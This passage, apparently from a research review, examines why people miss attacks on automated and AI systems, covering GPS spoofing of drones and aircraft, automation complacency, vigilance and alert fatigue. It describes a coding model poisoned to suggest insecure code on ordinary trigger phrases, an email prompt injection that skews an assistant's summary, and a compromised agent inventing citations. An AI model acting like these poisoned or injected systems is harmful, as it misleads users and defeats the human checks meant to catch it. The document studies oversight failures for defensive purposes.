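Roads had the fewest errors, but a gap this large between roads and the other two combined would occur by chance about one time in nine. Zhu and colleagues modelled the sequence of operators' actions and found two dominant strategies, which didn't differ significantly in how often they led to the right answer. People who spent more time on a suspected attack were right less often, and the two slowest radiologists in the mammogram study were also the least accurate. Difficult cases take longer, so this doesn't mean people should hurry.

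A second source is useful only where it would look different if the first were false. Over a suburb of identical street grids, the camera view could match the map even though the drone was miles from its reported position. Elfar and colleagues expressed this as a function, f(camera location, map location), which gives the probability that a person will judge correctly whether two places are the same. To estimate it, they showed people 100 pairs of places, asked how similar each pair looked and trained a model on the answers. If the model predicts that people will see two places as the same with probability s, then:

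f = s when the drone really is where the map shows it

f = 1 − s when it is somewhere else

If two places look alike enough for s to be 0.9, an operator has only a 10% chance of noticing that the drone is in the wrong one. The researchers used these predictions to plan routes over more distinctive ground and to advise operators when to check, while keeping their workload within a limit.

The 78% figure comes from favourable conditions. A notice named the drone and told the participant when to look, so the experiment measured whether people could judge a suspected attack but not whether they would suspect one unprompted. The hijacked drones also turned off course by at least 30 degrees. Elfar and colleagues warn that a careful attacker would add small errors that build up gradually, so the true and reported positions would stay close together and the same roads would remain in view.

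Software may be able to check for mismatches between a drone's video and its reported position more consistently than a person can. Davidovich, Nassi and Elovici (2022), in *VISAS*, automated this check and tested it in a simulator and on a real drone. Their method still relies on the camera's video being accurate.

### Pilots who had the evidence but no prompt

Pilots in a more recent experiment also had reliable evidence available, but they received no notice telling them to use it. For *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested 30 student pilots, from beginners to holders of commercial licences. In one flight, false data on the main display steered the pilot towards the wrong airport, while the map on a second screen still showed the aircraft's true position. In another, the display showed too high a speed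 during an approach in poor visibility, while a separate airspeed instrument showed the correct speed. In a third, the displayed speed dropped to zero soon after take-off although the engine was running normally.

All the participants noticed that something was wrong, but they seem to have first assumed that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. They spent an average of 70.7% of their viewing time on the group of displays that included the false data. Some then followed the wrong procedure and ignored instruments that were giving correct readings.

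More experienced pilots handled the flights better and were more likely to use the radio when unsure, which is another way to get independent evidence. They also responded sooner, after 42 seconds on average compared with 52 for beginners. That difference is less certain than it looks, because the published statistical test uses a critical value that doesn't fit three groups totalling 30 people. Experience didn't help pilots identify spoofing as the cause, and Durieux and colleagues found little awareness of it at any level of experience.

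Instrument failure was a reasonable first guess, and a pilot who therefore checks other instruments may come to no harm. If one display has failed, the others are probably sound. But if an attacker is feeding false signals to the GPS receiver, every display that uses GPS may be wrong in the same way. Agreement between those displays is then no evidence that they are right, and the pilot needs an instrument that works without GPS.

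The study doesn't report what share of the attacks pilots detected. It also has no false-alarm rate, because it reports no flights without an attack. The researchers left out the automatic alarms and air traffic controllers that might have helped a real crew. But real GPS interference can also set off false cockpit warnings, which would have made the evidence harder to interpret.

### Programmers given insecure code that works

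Programmers who use a coding assistant can also consult official documentation and examples on the web. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these other sources protect professionals from a sabotaged assistant. The researchers had trained a model on insecure examples, so that ordinary phrases in a programmer's request would make it suggest code with a security weakness. They didn't tell the participants that the model had been sabotaged or that the study concerned security.

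Thirty developers with an average of ten years' experience wrote code to encrypt social security numbers, query a student database and look up internet addresses. Ten used a generator, which writes a block of code from a description in English. Ten used a completion tool, which suggests the next piece of code as the programmer types. The other ten had no AI tool but could search the web. The table shows how many developers in each group wrote code with each weakness and, in brackets, the share who took it from the poisoned tool.

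| Weakness | Generator | Completion tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the code | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database query that an attacker can alter | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| System command that an attacker can alter | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

The difference between the two tools comes largely from how people started the task. Those with the generator usually asked it for a first draft, skimmed the result and checked that it ran. Most of those with the completion tool started with a web search. When they copied a whole example from a web page, the tool made no suggestions. When they typed the example out, they already knew what they wanted and often ignored the tool's suggestions.

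In the encryption task, several developers without an AI tool found the same web page with a secure example or followed the official documentation's recommendation, and so wrote safer code without spotting any danger. Oh and colleagues found in interviews that the non-specialists who produced secure code knew little about secure programming and had looked only for an example that worked. A good second source can therefore prevent harm even when nobody notices an attack. In the database query task, nine of the ten developers without an AI tool made the same mistake unaided, so either their sources were poor or they didn't use them well. The tenth said that the code had become secure by accident while removing errors.

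Twelve of the 30 developers worked in cybersecurity, four in each group. Oh and colleagues conclude that specialists don't necessarily handle poisoned suggestions better, and a count of individual results supports this. With the generator, specialists accepted 11 of 16 poisoned suggestions and the others accepted 22 of 24. With the completion tool, specialists did worse than the others, accepting 9 of 16 compared with 4 of 24. Four specialists per group are too few to show which kind of developer does better, but working in security didn't reliably stop people from accepting poisoned suggestions.

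Most of the specialists already knew about the kinds of weakness involved. One of them had chosen a secure encryption method, but when he asked the tool for help with an unrelated error, it suggested the weak method and he accepted it. He said afterwards, "I'm so rushed to finish the solution", and that he had no time to make the code secure. He was focused on making the program run, and running it couldn't have revealed the weakness, because insecure encryption still encrypts data. All but one of the 30 developers produced code that worked on every task.

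Another specialist rejected most of the poisoned code because he wasn't sure the tool was reliable, and said he would happily have used it otherwise. A developer like this would presumably reject sound suggestions too. The study couldn't measure this false-alarm rate because it had no group using an unpoisoned assistant. The developers were also paid $12 to do invented tasks in a limited time, and might take more care over code they were responsible for.

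The poisoned model, CodeGen, was small even for 2023, and its success rates come from an earlier generation of tools. Programmers now also use agents that write and run whole programs. HAT-Lab's malicious package and the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that people miss problems in those agents' work too. If an agent looks up documentation for programmers, they may also stop doing the separate search that protected some of the developers in 2023.

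### What counts as an independent source

The experiments differ in whether people had an untampered source to check against, and in whether anything prompted them to check.

| Work | Untampered source available | Prompt to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lung scans | None | None at first, then an explanation of the attack |
| Mammograms | None | Instruction to judge whether each image was real |
| Simulated drones | Live camera view | A notice naming the drone |
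| Simulated flights | Separate instruments, and a map in one flight | None, beyond the odd readings |
| Programming | Documentation and web examples | None |

The drone operators had both, and they did well for people with so little training. The pilots and programmers had only the source, and used it inconsistently. The radiologists had only their own eyes, and they missed most of the altered lung scans even after a full explanation. This pattern fits the idea that independent evidence matters more than expertise, but can't prove it, because the studies also differ in how good the forgeries were and how they counted success. No study gave one group of specialists a second source and withheld it from another. The programming experiment came closest. Everyone in it could search the web, but the generator made people less likely to do so.

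A second opinion based on the same tampered material isn't independent evidence. Mirsky and colleagues also gave their scans to an AI model that had won a $1 million competition for detecting lung cancer, and the tampering misled it on at least 56 of the 60 altered scans. A hospital that used such a model to check its radiologists would usually have found that the model agreed with them. The three radiologists also agreed closely with one another, and the researchers concluded that adding more would probably not have changed the results. Such agreement normally suggests that a diagnosis is right, but here the radiologists had all read the same altered scans.

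The better safeguard that Mirsky and colleagues propose is for the scanner to attach a digital signature to each scan, so that software can detect any later change to the file. The standard format for medical images already allowed this in 2019, but the researchers had never seen a hospital's imaging system use it. With signatures, radiologists would not have to spot tampering themselves, which people do badly. However, a signature only protects data that was true when the device signed it. If a drone's receiver signed its position reports, it would still put a valid signature on a false position during a spoofing attack.

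## Why do people miss the failures of a system that is usually right?

People miss the failures of a usually reliable system mainly because its good record changes where they look and what they expect to see. The student pilots and the programmers both had an untampered source to check, and often didn't use it. Psychologists have found several reasons why people don't check, or look straight at a problem and still do nothing. Some of these reasons apply to experienced professionals as much as to beginners. Not checking can also be sensible, so it is hard to say when an operator has made a mistake.

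### Competing tasks and automation complacency

The classic experiments on automation complacency used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in total. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes more fully what appears to be the first, with 24 people. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while the computer monitored four gauges for them.

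In each ten-minute period, 16 faults moved a gauge's pointer away from its normal position. If the computer caught a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the gauge within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel. They also said that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

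For half the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every period for some of them, and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. People whose computer varied in reliability caught about 82% of the faults it missed, compared with about 33% in the constant group. The gap appeared within the first 20 minutes and then widened. When the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but didn't catch up.

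The researchers had predicted this from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view unless something disturbs it. A computer that is equally reliable in every period gives them no reason to change their view. How reliable the computer was seemed to matter less than whether its reliability stayed constant, since people whose computer missed seven faults per period did no better than people whose computer missed two. But each of those subgroups had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference.

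A more reliable computer can therefore leave more faults uncorrected. The better constant computer misses two faults per period, and a person who catches a third of them leaves about 1.3 unnoticed. The changing computer misses an average of 4.5, but a person who catches 82% of those leaves only about 0.8.

In the second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task, and people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the computer's reliability changed. This rules out several simpler explanations for missed failures, because it shows that people could read the gauges, recognise a fault and respond within ten seconds. Automation with constant reliability made people worse at catching failures only when they had other tasks, which suggests that they saved effort on the one task the computer seemed to be handling. An office worker who starts an AI agent and turns to other work is in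 much the same position.

### Automation bias: when a recommendation replaces the evidence

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied computer aids in cockpits in the 1990s, divided the mistakes that automation bias causes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong prompt even though other evidence contradicts it.

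Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured how people respond when an automated aid misses an event or gives wrong advice in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students did a simplified flying task, some with an aid that announced important events and some without. Everyone had the same instruments, and the researchers told them the instruments were always correct. People without the aid responded to 97% of the events. When the aid failed to announce an event, people who had it responded only 59% of the time. When it recommended something the instruments contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time.

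Professional pilots made similar errors in a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published in 1998. The pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the other instruments showed no fire. Many of them later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. An investigator who relied on their accounts might have concluded that they had checked the other instruments.

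An attacker who controls an assistant's output can cause either kind of error. The hidden block in Barracuda's invoice email added a false priority action to a summary, which can lead the user to make an error of commission. An injected instruction can also make the assistant leave an urgent message out of a summary. This can lead to an error of omission, because the user assumes the summary is complete.

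### Long watches and rare events

Attention also lapses when people have a single task and no recommendation to rely on. Norman Mackworth studied this for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines, and reported the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps, and pressed a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last, so most of the decline came within the first hour.

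This seems to conflict with the 1993 finding that people who had only gauges to watch performed well, but the difference is probably due to the signals. A double jump was over in a moment, so any lapse of attention could cause a miss, whereas a displaced pointer stayed visible for ten seconds. Signs of an AI security event can be lasting, like a wrong fare on a page, or brief, like an agent's visit to a strange website, which may scroll past in a second.

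Rarity makes people miss things even when they can look for as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people also gave up sooner on pictures without one. Psychologists call the increase in misses the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it among trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

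People can miss a much larger share of targets when the targets are rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 forbidden items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of that gap could be because some items are easier to see than others.

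Psychologists disagree about why rare targets escape notice. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually lowers false alarms as well as hits. That pattern fits a shorter search and a stricter criterion. A stricter criterion can be the right response. Take an email reader with the d' of 1.88 from the phishing study, and suppose that one email in a hundred is phishing. To make as few mistakes as possible, the reader should call an email phishing only if the evidence is at least 99 times likelier to come from phishing than from ordinary mail:

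criterion = ln(99) / 1.88 ≈ 2.44

This reader would catch only about 7% of phishing emails, while wrongly flagging about four in ten thousand legitimate ones. But if a missed attack does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion for flagging an email falls to zero, and the reader catches 83% of phishing emails and wrongly flags 17% of legitimate ones. People who miss most rare attacks may therefore be able to tell them from legitimate mail, but be trying too hard to avoid false alarms.

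People may also miss rare targets because they answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that people who seldom see a target get used to answering "no" quickly, and could correct many of their misses if given the chance. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they could correct their answers.

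The newest explanation is that people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and Dewis and colleagues attribute most of the low-prevalence effect to mind wandering.

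The results support a link between mind wandering and errors more strongly than they support the idea that rarity causes mind wandering. The researchers compared several statistical models for displays that contained a T. One measure favoured, by roughly eight to ten to one, a model in which rarity affected neither accuracy nor mind wandering. The other measure barely separated the models that included mind wandering. Each person in the rare-target group also answered the question after only about 35 displays that contained a T, so there is little evidence about the cases that matter most.

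### Looking at a hazard without expecting to act

Some people watch attentively and still fail to respond. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers on a track at Volvo Cars. A hidden person simulated highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation did not react, so the driver had to respond.

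The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. With a group this size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%. The figure also combines collisions with cars and bags, and a driver who ran over a bag may have judged it harmless.

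Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act. Because the car had handled everything for half an hour, drivers could reasonably expect it to handle this too. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, found that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) examined the whole drive for 54 participants and found three patterns of behaviour before the object appeared that were associated with a later crash. Some drivers still looked as if they were supervising but had apparently stopped doing so in any useful sense.

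In related tests, no driver crashed when a more automated car asked the driver to take over before the same event. Drivers knew from the request that they had to deal with the hazard themselves. Without such a request, an operator who sees an AI agent open an unexpected file may wait for the agent or a safeguard to correct the problem. Software that records whether the operator had the window open, or even where they were looking, would count them as attentive.

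### Complacency and bias as one problem of attention

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed much of this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, because in both a person pays too little attention to evidence that could contradict the machine. Someone may never look at a gauge, or may look without taking in what it shows. They make an error of omission if they miss a problem the machine didn't flag, and an error of commission if they follow its bad advice.

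In their model, workload, the machine's reliability and the person's own attitudes all affect how readily attention drifts away from checking. Each time someone skips a check and nothing bad happens, skipping the next one seems safer. A noticeable failure reverses this for a while. A successful attack that leaves no visible trace therefore makes the user less likely to check next time, just as a run with no attack does.

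Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it. They also concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and that working in teams doesn't remove it. Consistent with this, more than a quarter of the Volvo drivers crashed despite clear instructions.

The behaviour called "complacency" doesn't require smugness. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simple computer network that learns from experience. The network has no attitude towards its work, but it reproduced the main complacency effect and the difference between constant and varying reliability.

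### When it makes sense not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki's more basic objection, in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), is that missing a failure doesn't prove that a person didn't look often enough. Someone who watches several things can't look at all of them at once, so they will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often than that. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, a discussion of the term in accident investigations, quotes their view that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator".

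The flight simulation supports this objection. Each undetected fault lasted ten seconds, so a participant who wanted to be sure of catching them all had to look at the gauges about 60 times every ten minutes. That meant 30 looks for each failure with the more reliable constant computer and about nine with the less reliable one. Every look also took attention away from the steering and fuel tasks that the researchers had told participants to focus on.

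*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best pattern of looking for a simulation of this type and compared it with earlier data. The best pattern was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation looked less efficiently than others, which supports the claim that they were complacent. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

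Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that complacency needs a standard of adequate checking. The experiments covered so far meet it to different degrees:

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Standard for enough checking |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulation, 1993 | Failures caught | None in the original; a later model supplied one |
| Flying task with an aid, 1999 | Responses to events and to wrong advice | Instruments gave the right answer, but no standard for how often to look |
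| Volvo test track, 2018 | Gaze and crashes | Drivers were already looking, so extra looks were not the issue |
| HAT-Lab, 2026 | Reports of anything unusual | None |

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had participants run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, and they recorded which ones participants opened. Participants checked too little to verify the aid's advice, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. This is good evidence of incomplete checking, and it supports the link between complacency and errors of commission. It doesn't establish that complete checking would have been the best use of the participants' time.

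A simple rule shows what is at stake. A check is worth making when

p × h × L > c

where p is the chance that something is wrong, h the chance that the check would reveal it, L the loss it would prevent and c the cost of checking. If one fare comparison in a hundred contained the $10 error from HAT-Lab's travel task, even a perfect check would save ten cents on average, so few people should spend several minutes on it. A false report of severe depression does far more harm, and rereading a patient's answers is easily worth the time even if errors are rare.

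The rule is harder to apply to attacks than to ordinary faults, because past results are a poor guide to p and an attacker who hides the evidence reduces h. Someone who skips a check after months of good results may therefore have correctly judged the risk of an ordinary fault but not the risk of an attack.

Moray and Inagaki's concern about blame also applies to the people who supervise machines today. Calling them complacent explains very little if their job requires more attention than people can sustain. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out, for example, that long periods of supervision reduce drivers' ability to take back control, and that drivers may not have enough time to regain awareness of the road.

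### How automation erodes the skill to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial control rooms and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people end up monitoring machines. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and deal with the situations it can't handle. Those situations tend to be unusual and difficult, so they demand more skill than everyday operation. But people's skills fade because the machine now does the everyday work that gave them practice. Bainbridge also cited Mackworth's research to argue that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour.

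People apparently lose track of what a machine is doing much faster than they lose the ability to do its job. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do the flight tasks manually for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then manually again. People repeated this cycle four times and showed no lasting loss of performance when they resumed control. But while a task was automated, they reported only 50% of the automation's small deviations in steering, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management.

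Evidence from hospitals suggests that months of using AI may weaken doctors' skills. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and didn't assign doctors to use the AI at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

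Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight depends on, and that beginners who delegate a task may never acquire them. Their position paper reviews other people's research, some of which bears only indirectly on the claim. For example, they cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker connectivity between brain regions, but this doesn't measure whether those people would notice a compromised agent.

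### What changes with language models

Recent work with language models confirms that people follow bad advice from a machine that usually gives good advice. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school coined the term "cognitive surrender" in February 2026 for people who adopt an AI system's judgment as their own. They gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant secretly set to answer some correctly and others incorrectly. Participants did better than people without an assistant when it was right, and worse when it was wrong. Following the wrong answers was an error of commission like those of 1999, except that these participants had no infallible instruments to consult and could check an answer only by working it out themselves.

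A more important change is that much of the evidence people check now comes from the system they are supposed to be checking. In the flight simulation, the gauges showed the true state of the aircraft whether or not the computer detected a fault. According to the studies that Mitchell and colleagues review, experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and treat code that passes its tests as correct. Other users take fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. In HAT-Lab's web-search task, the compromised agent supplied invented citations as part of the attack, so a user who checked only that the answer had citations would have been falsely reassured.

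Language models may also hide the variation in reliability that kept people alert in the 1993 study. Participants whose computer varied in reliability could notice when it got worse, because more pointers stayed out of place. An AI agent may be excellent at one task and poor at the next, yet describe both results in the same confident prose. Its reliability would then seem constant to users. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language and is less able to see that the quality has dropped.

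HAT-Lab can't show how quickly people become complacent about an agent, because its participants never saw one do a long series of tasks correctly. Studies of longer sessions come closer to the conditions of the 1993 experiment. In such work on coding agents, people caught fewer dangerous actions as the session went on.

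## How do false alarms change the response to the next alert?

An alert can draw someone back to a system they have stopped checking, but false alarms make people slower to act on the next alert and more likely to ignore it. This reaction is partly sensible, because attacks are so rare that most alerts from even an accurate detector are false, and a responder who treated every alert as an emergency would get little else done.

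### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that a detector examines 100,000 events, 10 of which are attacks. It has a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, so on average it flags 9.5 attacks and about 1,000 harmless events. The responder receives about 1,009 alerts, of which 0.9% are real. The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

P(attack | alert) = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, or the share of events that are attacks (0.0001 in this example), h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

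*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' theorem to software that looks for intruders on a computer network. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real.

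Catching more attacks hardly raises the share of alerts that are real. If the detector in the first example caught all 10 attacks, that share would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its value would raise it to 8.7%. People can be very confident that an unflagged event is not an attack, since only about one in 200,000 is.

Axelsson's attack rates were assumptions, and he knew of no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms. Judging from research in places such as power stations and paper mills, he expected most operators to lose faith in a detector if half its alarms were false.

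### Habituation, discounting and lack of time

People may respond less to alerts for several reasons, and the term "alert fatigue" covers all of them. Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus because it keeps recurring, and it can happen even if every alert is real. Someone may also discount alerts because experience has taught them that most are false. Or they may take alerts seriously but have no time to open them all. These explanations make different predictions:

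| Explanation | What weakens the response | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Seeing the same alert many times | A break, or an alert that looks different |
| Discounting | A low share of real alerts | More accurate alerts, or a way to check them |
| Lack of time | Too many alerts or too much other work | Fewer alerts or more staff |

To separate the effect of habituation from the effect of an alarm's accuracy, a researcher has to change one condition and hold the others steady. Research on browser warnings has tested habituation most directly, while experiments on alarms have mainly varied how often the alarm is right.

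Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the student, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

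This pattern suggests discounting, because the response followed the share of true alarms. But matching the response rate to that share is a poor way to discount unless people can tell which alarms are more likely to be true. Suppose that a quarter of the alarms are true, they all look alike, and missing a real event is as bad as answering a false alarm. Someone who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). If missing a real event is much worse, the best policy may be to answer every alarm.

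Matching would leave most real alerts unopened at the base rates of computer security. A responder who matched the 0.9% reliability in the first example would open about nine of the 1,009 alerts and, choosing at random, would have less than a one-in-ten chance of opening even one of the real ones. This calculation applies matching far below the 25% reliability that Bliss and colleagues tested. It also assumes random choice, while security staff can usually see details that make some alerts more suspicious than others.

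People don't always match, either. In *Knowing When to Pass*, Elder et al. gave people AI recommendations in a betting task that rewarded risk. Behaviour fitted the matching model only when the AI system was less reliable, and only for recommendations to act. Participants also undervalued the advice, although it improved their results. How people respond to an unreliable signal therefore depends partly on what they stand to gain or lose.

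People also ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them against other data, although this depended on how busy they were. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek report this in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, which describes four experiments with 256 people that varied alarm reliability, access to information about whether an alarm was valid, and workload. Habituation alone doesn't easily explain this, since being able to check an alarm doesn't make it less repetitive. The finding also fits the drone experiment, in which people could check each notice against the camera and did well even though nearly half the notices were false.

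Each participant in HAT-Lab did only three tasks, so they had little chance to tire of alerts. An office worker who had already dismissed hundreds of false alerts might well notice even fewer attacks than the participants did.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two ways of trusting an alerting system. Compliance means taking the action an alert calls for when it appears. Reliance means leaving a system to work unchecked, which includes assuming all is well when there is no alert. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, people may stop leaving the building when they hear it, but they can still sleep soundly when it is quiet. If the detector has instead missed a real fire, they have reason to check the kitchen at night, but they still have reason to leave when it sounds.

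In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. Dixon and Wickens tested this with pilots who flew a simulated drone while an automated aid monitored four gauges. More misses affected only reliance, as expected. More false alarms seemed to affect both, but the measurements were too imprecise to confirm this.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, designed a more sensitive test for 32 students. Participants used a joystick to follow a target and watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of the 80 trials, the needle moved out of its safe range, which counted as a failure. One group had no aid for detecting failures, and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught every failure but also raised 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Participants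 knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to failures (d') | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time when the aid correctly raised an alarm | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

False alarms reduced compliance. People who had experienced them took about four times as long to respond to a real alarm as people with a perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They eventually responded to 93% of the real alarms, but they also accepted 35% of the false ones, so they were slower and less accurate than people with no aid.

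Misses had no measurable effect on compliance. When this aid sounded, people responded as quickly as those with the perfect aid. But they no longer took its silence to mean that nothing had failed, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed. People in the 1993 flight simulation caught far fewer of the failures missed by a computer whose reliability stayed constant. People have little reason to be complacent about an aid that misses four failures in five when they have been warned about it.

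False alarms also reduced reliance, which was surprising because this aid never missed a failure. Participants could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded, but they followed the target less accurately than people with the perfect aid, even in trials with no alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is so noticeable that it damages trust in the whole system. They also consider that people may have been checking the gauge in advance to prepare for the next alarm. That would have made sense in this experiment, where an alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, but real systems are usually silent for much longer.

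Each group had about eight people. Results also differ across studies on whether false alarms do more damage than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which tested cockpit alerts, misses did more damage. A false alarm does little harm if the pilot can dismiss it at a glance, whereas the gauge in the 2006 experiment required mental arithmetic.

### Is 70% reliable enough?

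In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 comparisons from 16 studies and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one if it is right less than about 70% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for this threshold was 63% to 77%.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with stricter methods. They estimated the threshold at 65%, close to the earlier estimate, but their interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse, and without those two they could not have estimated a threshold. Both studies came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

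Even a firm threshold would be hard to apply to security alerts, because these analyses define "reliability" as the share of all judgments that are correct. The detector in the first example classifies 99% of events correctly, yet 99% of its alerts are false. A detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% of events correctly. Rein and colleagues met the same problem when they assessed software that predicts whether two aircraft will come too close. Its accuracy was above the threshold if they counted every harmless pair of aircraft it had ignored as a correct judgment, and below it if they counted none of them.

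The share of alerts that are real seems a more useful measure for a responder, but Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between that share and how much an aid helped, possibly because the studies used such different tasks. Security teams therefore have no well-supported figure for how many false alarms are too many.

### What happens in hospitals

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days in one hospital's five intensive care units. They examined over 12,000 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

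Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital to test whether false alarms slow their responses. In *Association between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, they report that 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses took longer to reach a patient when more of these alarms had sounded in the previous two hours.

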